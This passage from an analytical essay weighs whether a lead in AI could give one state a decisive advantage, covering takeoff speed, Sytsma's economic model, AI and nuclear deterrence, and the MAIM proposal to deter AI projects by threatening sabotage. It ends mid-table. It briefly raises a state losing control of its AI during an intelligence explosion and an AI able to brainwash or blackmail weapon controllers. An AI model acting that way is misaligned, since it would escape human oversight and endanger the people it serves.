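Diffusion is less of an obstacle to a lasting lead if it happens slowly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that leaks and spying mostly run at human speed, even when AI makes research much faster. Spies still have to win people's trust, and employees still have to decide to change jobs. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but did not have a bomb until four years after the United States.

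Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 3 years, or even 0.3 years, might be as useful as a 30-year lead would have been then. No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its machines secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project would be easier to keep secret because it is much smaller than a national economy. He put the chance that a single project could take over a world changing this fast at 30 per cent or more.

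He later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose one project has 100 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 100 ideas a year, it is a year behind. If faster research everywhere lets it gain 1,000 a year, it is only about five weeks behind.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which the other project can also use, the time gap shrinks dramatically. So faster progress mainly helps a leader that produces much of the progress itself and keeps it secret. He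 guessed that having 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research in one company at the start might be enough.

His point about human speed still partly holds after the correction, but how much depends on whether the copiers have advanced AI. If only the leader had very advanced AI, human engineers elsewhere would take months to work out how a product was made, and by then it would be out of date. If followers had AI nearly as good as the leader's, they would copy faster too. With today's lag of several months, followers would usually have strong systems of their own, but they might not if progress became many times faster.

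### What a seven-month lead could be worth

At the current pace, seven months is a moderate gap. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven months equals about 8 points. Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The pace for models that do not reason at length before answering is 6 points a year, and at that pace seven months would equal only 3.5 points.

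Much faster progress would change this. Sytsma cites estimates that improvements in AI software now have about the same effect as doubling a developer's computing power every six months. If AI took over the research, the doubling time might fall to one or two months. The table shows how many times more computing power a follower would need to make up for its worse software, using Epoch's shortest, average and longest lags.

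| Lag | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 2.2 | 11 | 128 |
| 14 months | 5 | 128 | about 16,000 |

A lag that stays at seven months thus grows from a factor of about 2 to a factor of 128, provided the follower speeds up too, seven months after the leader. If the follower stayed at the old pace while the leader doubled every month for a year, the factor would reach about 2,300. If the leader ran out of improvements, the follower would reach the same limit seven months later and the gap would close. By then, the leader would have had a few months to turn better software into a more lasting advantage.

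Physical industry would probably grow more slowly than software improves. Davidson estimates that the number of robots and factories would take about a year to double after AGI, though he has since become more open to faster growth. At that rate, a seven-month head start would give the leader only 1.5 times as much industry as an otherwise equal rival. The leader might therefore have vastly better software but only somewhat more weapons. It could still win a conflict by using its software to break into the other side's computers or design a weapon that works in small numbers, but a war that depended on producing millions of drones would be much closer.

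### When does a temporary lead become permanent?

Sytsma's RAND report models the economic side of this more fully. It defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a lead that widens by itself until the follower has no realistic way to close it. This is weaker than a decisive capability advantage, because Sytsma does not claim that the richer side could force the poorer one to obey.

The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, with gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware. The economic gap can widen even without an intelligence explosion. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

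βρ > λₓλ_z.

Here β is how much wider use of AI improves the technology, for instance by generating data, and ρ is how much better technology leads to wider use. The right-hand side multiplies the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would shrink on their own. If both would shrink by 20 per cent a year, it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The lead then grows if β and ρ are both 0.3, since their product is 0.09, but the follower catches up if both are 0.1, since their product is 0.01. The leader can therefore extend its lead even while technology steadily spreads to the follower. When hardware is scarce, the leader can get a similar effect by spending its extra income on chips.

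Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations in which the leader began with a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth, the two sides converged. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years, and 96 per cent of those runs involved something like an intelligence explosion. In the rest, the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the two sides converged.

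Sytsma had little evidence for several of the most important quantities and drew their values evenly from wide ranges, so "about half" should not be read as a probability. For the effect of a technology lead on its own growth, the range ran from −0.3 to 0.5, so in roughly five of every eight runs a lead sped up its own growth by assumption. The simulations are better evidence about what would follow from an intelligence explosion than about whether one will happen. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and stays under its owner's control, and leaves out alliances.

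Sytsma also considers what happens if the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains once the leader is five times richer. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of cases with one. Acting earlier helped, but strong restrictions still prevented the gap in only about a quarter of cases with an explosion. A follower can use this policy only if it controls something the leader needs.

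### From a large lead to a decisive one

Even a very large lead in AI might not let one state dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in capability would be enough. If AI improves through many small levels, a state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They add that military strength may still depend on large numbers of weapons, which better AI would not produce overnight.

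Theft could also close a lead quickly, because a government that stole the leader's model would immediately have the same model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, while keeping out the best-resourced governments takes level 5. Kokotajlo himself, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, called Chinese theft of a leading American model "quite plausible". But running a stolen model takes chips. On Segal's 2025 figures, China could run only about a fifth as many copies as the United States, which would also have more computing power to develop the next model. Theft would therefore do more to close a lead in ideas than a lead in hardware.

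Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that an intelligence explosion, the fastest route to a large lead, is the route most likely to end with the leading state losing control of its AI, because it would leave little time to check each new system. If that happened, neither the leading state nor its rivals would hold a decisive advantage. They admit that none of their points is conclusive, and that AI might improve cybersecurity enough to prevent theft.

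Some claims about AI and power are more modest than they sound. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, which could be true even if no state came close to dominating the rest. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose influence as AGI emerges. Even the first country to develop AGI could lose influence, for example if its allies became frightened of it.

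For an advantage to be decisive and not just large, all of the following would probably have to be true:

- AI research speeds up a great deal before diminishing returns slow it down, or a slower economic lead keeps compounding for many years.
- The leader makes most of the important discoveries itself and prevents others from copying, buying or stealing them.
- The lead lasts long enough for the leader to turn better software into weapons, industry or control of its rivals' computers.
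- The other states, acting together, cannot stop the project or cut off something it needs.
- The leader can prevent or survive retaliation, including nuclear retaliation.
- The leader stays in control of its own AI.

Very fast progress would make some of these conditions easier to meet and others harder. It would give rivals less time to copy the leader or organise against it, but it would also make the AI harder to control and give rivals more reason to attack early. The measurements from 2026 mostly concern the second condition, where they are evidence against a decisive advantage. China has stayed within about a year of the American frontier with much less computing power, and American companies still sell access to many of their best models. Neither fact would be strong evidence if progress became ten times faster, or if the United States began keeping its best systems to itself.

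## Would nuclear weapons still protect the weaker states?

A state with far better AI than everyone else would still lack a decisive capability advantage if a rival could destroy its cities in reply to an attack. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, claims that the leader's military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", but several specialists in nuclear strategy think he is wrong.

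A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It is secure if enough weapons would survive any attack to do more damage than the attacker would accept. A state with a secure second strike can deter an enemy without matching its arsenal or having any hope of winning a war.

James Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) explains why nuclear weapons protect weaker states. Until they existed, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's population, so the larger economy and army tended to win. Fearon compares those conflicts to wrestling matches, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. North Korea has less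 than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and its ruler probably cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him.

### How many warheads have to survive?

Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads and North Korea perhaps 60. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts Russia's stockpile at about 4,400, and The News reports SIPRI's figure for the United States as about 3,700.

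Suppose a leader attacks a country that has 600 warheads. If the attack is 95 per cent effective, 30 warheads survive. If it is 99 per cent effective, 6 survive. If the leader can also intercept half of the survivors, 15 or 3 get through. The same percentages give very different results for larger and smaller arsenals:

| | Stockpile | Left after a 95% effective strike | Left after a 99% effective strike |
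|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 220 | 44 |
| United States | 3,700 | 185 | 37 |
| China | 620 | 31 | 6 |
| North Korea | 60 | 3 | 0 or 1 |

These figures may overstate China's ability to retaliate. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from their missiles, and warheads that survived an attack there would be of little use if no missiles survived to carry them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had at most about 34 warheads with operational forces in January.

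Averages also don't show how widely the number of surviving weapons can vary. Suppose 60 of the 600 warheads are on one submarine, and the attacker is sure to destroy everything else. If it has a 90 per cent chance of sinking the submarine, an average of 6 warheads survive, as in the 99 per cent case, but the actual number will be either 0 or 60.

Nobody knows how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described two schools of thought to 80,000 Hours in March 2026. Most academics hold that destroying even 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be no real victory, because the remaining tenth would devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long shaped American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Winter-Levy thinks that what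 counts as unacceptable damage is a political question that nobody can settle in advance.

China's behaviour suggests that a small number of weapons can be enough. *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025) describes how China relied for decades on a small force that could survive a first strike and hit an attacker's cities. The number needed must also depend on what is at stake. The prospect of losing three cities would surely stop a government from attacking over a trade dispute, but it might not stop one that expected to lose everything if it waited.

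A leader also has to decide how sure it needs to be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a simple formula for the smallest prize, V, that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I is what the attacker loses by striking, whatever the outcome. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth 102 to justify a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success, about 12 at 90 per cent, and only about 2 at 99 per cent.

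But the leader can't observe π. Suppose its analysts calculate a 99 per cent chance of success, but there is a one-in-ten chance that their model is wrong and the true figure is 50 per cent. The overall chance of success is then 94 per cent, and the prize has to be worth more than 7. Doubts about the model may therefore protect the weaker state more than its last few warheads do. The formula applies only if the leader loses nothing by waiting. A leader that feared an attack, or expected its rival to catch up, would accept worse odds.

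The same paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this restraint because the loser could no longer retaliate. That assumes the loser's nuclear weapons would no longer protect it, which is the question in dispute.

### Why a disarming attack is hard

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that AI will probably not undo nuclear deterrence unless it advances very fast. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani lists three ways to remove a rival's ability to retaliate. A state could destroy the whole arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", which means it must find every submarine and mobile launcher and hit every silo. It could disable the command systems that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build defences good enough to stop the missiles the rival launches.

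AI could help with all three. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can read, and machine learning is well suited to finding a missile truck in that data. Submarines are harder to find because they are quiet, the ocean is vast and noisy, and radar barely penetrates seawater. AI might still help by combining faint traces from many kinds of sensor.

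The attacker's main difficulty is having to destroy every launcher at once. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one.

The defender can make its launchers harder to find by hanging nets over roads, building decoys, moving its trucks faster, or jamming and misleading sensors. Winter-Levy stresses that many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced technology, so a country could keep its deterrent without matching the leader's AI. The RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may improve deception more than detection and so act as a "fog of war machine", as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence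 for Deterrence* reports. Rivals could also attack the leader's AI directly. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* warns that operators may struggle to tell such an attack from an ordinary malfunction, which would give the leader another reason to distrust its system's output.

Command systems are probably more exposed, mainly to cyberattack, and Winter-Levy considers this the most uncertain part of the problem. The American system has more than 150 components, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. Fearon recommends isolating such systems much more thoroughly from outside networks. He also points out that disabling them would only give the attacker time, and it would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

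Some states have prepared for the total loss of their command systems. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed its leadership. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A weaker state might therefore automate its retaliation to deter a better-armed state, but this would raise the risk of accidental war.

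Missile defence has the worst record of the three. A defender has less than 30 minutes to track warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and distinguish them from decoys that cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States may spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. SIPRI cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned system. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways, and Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo partly for this reason.

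Fearon adds that nobody can test a disarming strike. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run, but a first strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to mislead the attacker. AI could run better simulations, but the attacker would have no good way to tell whether they were accurate.

Fearon means his argument to cover superintelligence too, but it is weaker there. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He objects that no useful discussion of policy is possible if writers may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow. That is a fair reason not to plan around such powers, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would lack them.

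### What if the leader could build everything more cheaply?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, rather than physics, has protected second-strike forces. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and producing military hardware tenfold. The leading state could then afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to look for launchers and submarines, and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

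The argument requires only AI that can do most of the design, engineering and paperwork in the aerospace industry, not superintelligence. Pimpale's longer companion piece, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038, with about 100,000 interceptors in space. It estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would take two to five years to build what it needed.

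His central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each extra weapon the other buys. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence can never keep up. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the defence would win easily.

However, cutting the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 would take a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold cut that Pimpale forecasts would bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the other side could still add cheap decoys. His evidence for the tenfold cut is also incomplete. He looks at two rocket companies whose spending on research and administration is mostly for mental work. Other costs, including materials and factory labour, make up 31 to 51 per cent of their spending. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs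 would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the other costs would also have to fall by 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that some of this fall is plausible because many bought components are expensive due to engineering and testing. For example, a sensor that satellites use to orient themselves can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

He is on firmer ground in arguing that missile defence and a first strike reinforce each other. The United States has 44 interceptors, and he puts the chance that each hits its target at 55 per cent. If 30 warheads survived a first strike, about 10 would get past them. If only 6 survived, the defender could fire seven interceptors at each and would have about a 98 per cent chance of stopping them all. Decoys would change this again. If each of the 6 warheads travelled with nine convincing decoys, three or four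 would probably get through. (All of this assumes that the interceptors fail independently and are in the right place.)

Pimpale also thinks that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could cut the deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. If so, reluctance to cause mass deaths, one of the moral restraints on American leaders during their nuclear monopoly, would hold leaders back less. But the estimate depends on the strike going to plan, and a government that trusted it might be too willing to consider a first strike.

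### Where the two sides really disagree

The two sides agree on much. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress in AI could open "windows of vulnerability" before a threatened state had time to respond. Pimpale accepts that deterrence has lasted because it is hard to break, and that a defender could expand its arsenal, raise its alert level, seek a treaty or sabotage the leader's AI projects.

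They disagree about some facts, such as whether sensors and AI could see through deliberate deception. Pimpale cites research showing that moving submarines sometimes leave a wake that satellite radar can detect. Winter-Levy mentions the same method but doubts that anyone could watch enough ocean continuously. He also cites Tom Stefanick's estimate that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Geist goes further than Winter-Levy and thinks parts of the search problem may be too hard for any computer to solve. Experiments could settle some of these disagreements, although governments would probably keep the results secret.

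Much of the remaining dispute comes from different assumptions about the speed of progress. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve new American missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. At that rate, Stefanick's 20 years would pass in two. By late 2026, AI models could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Pimpale's companion piece had put this in the early 2030s, so his dates may be too late for software, though not necessarily for building satellites.

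Both sides would also need time to deploy new hardware. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first of the new American submarines, begun in 2020, was due for completion in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Kristensen and Korda report that America's next land-based missile is at least four years late and Russia's more than eight. If a leader could build its system in two to five years, a defender's new submarines would arrive too late, but nets, decoys and extra trucks might be ready in time. The leader also depends on launch sites, factories and a military bureaucracy, and Pimpale's estimate is optimistic by the standards of recent weapons programmes.

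The weaker state's response matters most, and Pimpale makes a strong assumption about it. In his example, the leader's costs collapse while the weaker state's stay the same. But if China stayed seven months behind the United States, then seven months into the project it would have AI as good as the United States had at the start, long before the project was finished. It could use that AI to cut the cost of its own missiles and decoys. Pimpale expects secrecy and AI-driven research to widen the gap, so his conclusion depends on the same forces that would have to produce a decisive lead.

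A defender can respond only to what it notices. Satellites, drones and interceptors in these numbers would be visible for years. Software that extracted more from existing satellite images might go unnoticed, and Winter-Levy considers this the likelier source of a surprise. But better software alone would not provide the missile defence that Pimpale's scheme needs to stop the weapons that survive a first strike. A leader that kept its advance hidden would therefore have an imperfect first strike and no missile defence, because building that defence would warn the other side.

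China is already responding to the risk that American AI could help find and destroy its missiles. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found military researchers worried about this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July. This supports Winter-Levy's expectation that threatened states will adapt. But two of the Chinese researchers also wrote that AI could cut the time for American decisions about nuclear use from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states afraid of losing their weapons will move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. Deterrence might then still prevent conquest while accidental nuclear war became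 more likely.

The evidence so far favors Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case if the leader is months ahead. If the leader were years ahead, with AI far beyond human ability, most of their technical arguments would weaken. The weaker state's protection would then depend mainly on the leader's doubts about whether an untested plan would work. Those doubts might prevent an attack but not coercion. A leader that could probably keep its losses to a few cities could take more risks in a crisis, and its rival would have to decide whether the leader was bluffing.

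### States without nuclear weapons, and pressure short of war

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Many others rely on those of an ally, most often the United States. This arrangement can protect them from Russia or China, but not from the United States if it holds the decisive lead. Some are looking for alternatives. SIPRI reports that several European states, including Germany, want nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain, and that in March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal.

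A state without such an ally could try to build its own bomb. Most states have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to do this, so a government seeking protection from a lawless superpower might first have to break or leave the treaty. It would also be vulnerable until it had a nuclear force that could survive an attack.

Even for states that have them, nuclear weapons deter conquest much better than lesser harms. Suppose a country rates the harm of nuclear war at 1,000, of being conquered at 500, and of losing a trade dispute at 1. It would be worth running a risk of nuclear war of up to 50 per cent to avoid conquest, but only up to 0.1 per cent to avoid losing the trade dispute. The leading state can make the same calculation, so it will not take nuclear threats over trade very seriously. It might therefore use many small demands to gain what it could never get by demanding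 it all at once.

Nuclear powers have recently suffered direct attacks without using their weapons. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and both countries took steps to avoid escalation. Ukraine has used smuggled drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Covert attacks are even harder to deter. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a threat of punishment is less effective when the victim can't be sure who was responsible.

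Winter-Levy replies that economic and covert pressure has a poor record against nuclear states when the issue matters enough to those states. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it do what they want. But North Korea has already given up most of what trade with them could offer. A country that depended on the leader's AI for its hospitals, banks and power grid would have far more to lose, and the leader could cut off that service without invading.

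Nuclear weapons would protect a weaker state's survival better than its rights under most treaties. The state could not credibly threaten war over a patent ruling or a broken tariff agreement. Breaching a limit on AI training runs might be different, because a state that expected to lose its deterrent as a result would have reason to treat the breach as a threat to its survival.

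## Can rivals stop a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage?

A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent could attack its rival's AI project before the project succeeded. If everybody expected this, perhaps nobody would start such a project. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues built a strategy on this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable each other's AI projects.

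### How the threat would work

Suppose the United States were close to building superintelligence. If it lost control of the system, China would be in danger along with everyone else. If it kept control, China would be at its mercy. China would want to stop the project in either case, so it wouldn't need to work out which was more likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could stop a bid for dominance fairly easily. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre full of hot, expensive chips, which missiles can reach and hackers can often get into. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could interfere during construction. The researchers conclude that the AI superpowers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters each from seeking dominance, and that MAIM can begin working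 without a treaty.

States would escalate their response in steps, starting with spying and then covertly spoiling or slowing a rival's training runs. They would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to physical attacks, and finally to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

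They also list measures to keep the standoff stable:

- Each side explains in advance how it would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.
- Nobody fortifies its data centres. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable.
- States build large data centres far from cities.
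- Inspectors check what the data centres are doing, so that rivals leave ordinary commercial services alone. AI systems might eventually do this without revealing secrets.
- Governments keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which threats might not deter.

The standoff is supposed to give states time to agree on ways of verifying what the others are doing, not to last for decades.

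A deterrent works only if the other side knows what would trigger the threatened action and expects to be left alone if it complies, since otherwise it has no reason to comply. The state making the threat must also be able to detect the trigger in time and must seem both able and willing to act. Critics have challenged MAIM on all of these conditions, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to many of their objections.

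### Where is the line?

The proposal's main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that matches a world-class researcher, works 100 times as fast, and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers will hand their research over to AI gradually. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to advanced AI development.) If every step is small, China never has an obvious moment to act, which Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing" problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Developers in both countries already say their models speed up their research, so a rival that drew the line at full automation would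 have to distinguish AI doing most of the work from AI doing all of it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how devastating it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. If talks failed to make the line clear, a first small act of sabotage would do so.

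This is a good answer to the objection that a threat must be precise. But the two sides might disagree for months about whether research had become autonomous, whereas both would notice if the power grid failed. The comparison with law is weaker still, because a court decides what "reasonable" means in each case, while under MAIM the state that felt threatened would decide.

Abecassis also thinks this line comes too late, because a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections are for months to years, and that inspections could support earlier lines with more room for error. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Those lines are far easier to monitor, but they would delay many of AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

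### Could rivals see a bid coming?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that threats of sabotage often couldn't stop a bid for dominance, because rivals would struggle to tell how far a project had advanced. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to confirm it. Spying creates its own dangers, because an operation that monitors a project can also steal from it.

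A state might miss a real bid for dominance, or it might attack a harmless project. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid, and an intelligence agency detects 90 per cent of real bids but also flags 5 per cent of ordinary projects. Out of 100 projects, it would flag four or five real bids and about five ordinary ones, so about half its alarms would be false even though it classifies most projects correctly. It could raise fewer false alarms by demanding more evidence, but it would then miss more real bids.

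Arnold's worst case is a spiral in which each side fears being attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so each considers attacking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause premature attacks, but say any race to superintelligence carries this risk. They argue that China would spy on American laboratories and worry about them even if no one had proposed MAIM. They are right that MAIM didn't create the problem, but it could make it worse, because a government that had promised to act on its suspicions might find it harder to wait for better evidence.

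Their remedy is inspection, and they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept it. MIRI's Abecassis finds this circular because China can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat meant to secure them. China could instead threaten targets it can see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but this would look like blackmail. The problem may be less serious than Abecassis suggests, since very large data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can show that one exists and roughly how much power it uses, though not what it is training.

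### Would sabotage work, and would anyone dare?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would succeed reliably. A developer can rebuild a data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread the work over several sites. Abecassis adds that developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but never stopped it.

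Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as it would if rivals destroyed the project, so it may decide that it has little to lose by trying. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 5. The state will go ahead if it sees more than a 5 per cent chance of success, so its rivals would have to convince it that sabotage works at least 95 per cent of the time. If they could also threaten a further loss of 45 after a failed attempt, it would need a 34 per cent chance. Punishment therefore deters much better than sabotage alone, but it brings both sides closer to war.

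Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also note that AI chip supply chains are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

A delay might matter more than the critics suggest. If China is about seven months behind, sabotage that delayed the United States by seven months would eliminate the US lead. But the United States could sabotage Chinese projects too, and in a longer race a delay would only postpone the problem.

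A state capable of sabotaging a rival's AI project might still not dare to try. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments see training an AI model as normal business but firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. A Chinese leader might prefer a future under American dominance to an immediate risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, just as they changed towards nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

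Delaney later put rough numbers on the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by six months, and if it did so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. These are one person's guesses, but together they imply only about a 25 per cent chance of all three, even though he thinks each step is more likely than not.

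### Would a state that complied be left alone?

A state has little reason to hold back if its rivals will sabotage it anyway, or will race ahead once it stops. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while speeding up its own. He also thinks China would probably accept limits on itself if it were frightened enough to attack.

Covert sabotage makes this assurance harder to give. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage could go unnoticed because training runs sometimes fail by chance. But a state can't take warning from an attack it doesn't notice. If it suspects sabotage but can't tell who did it, it can't find out which of its activities provoked the attacks or negotiate an end to them. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who was responsible, because the risk of losing the project is itself a deterrent. That risk might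 make a state hesitate to start a project, but it doesn't give the state a reason to trust that stopping would protect it.

A third country could also undermine the bargain, since an understanding between the United States and China would not bind Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models.

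In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr fears that MAIM would produce what he and his RAND colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and harden their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the American AI industry more resilient.

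This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on leaving data centres exposed. The disagreement comes largely from different forecasts. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single advance would let one state dominate. If he is right, threats to attack data centres would add danger for little benefit. But if one project pulled far ahead, the hardened data centres he favours would protect it from everyone who wanted to stop it.

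### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which nuclear powers can destroy each other whoever strikes first. The two differ in important ways, most of which Wildeford and Delaney identified:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threats to sabotage AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress in research |
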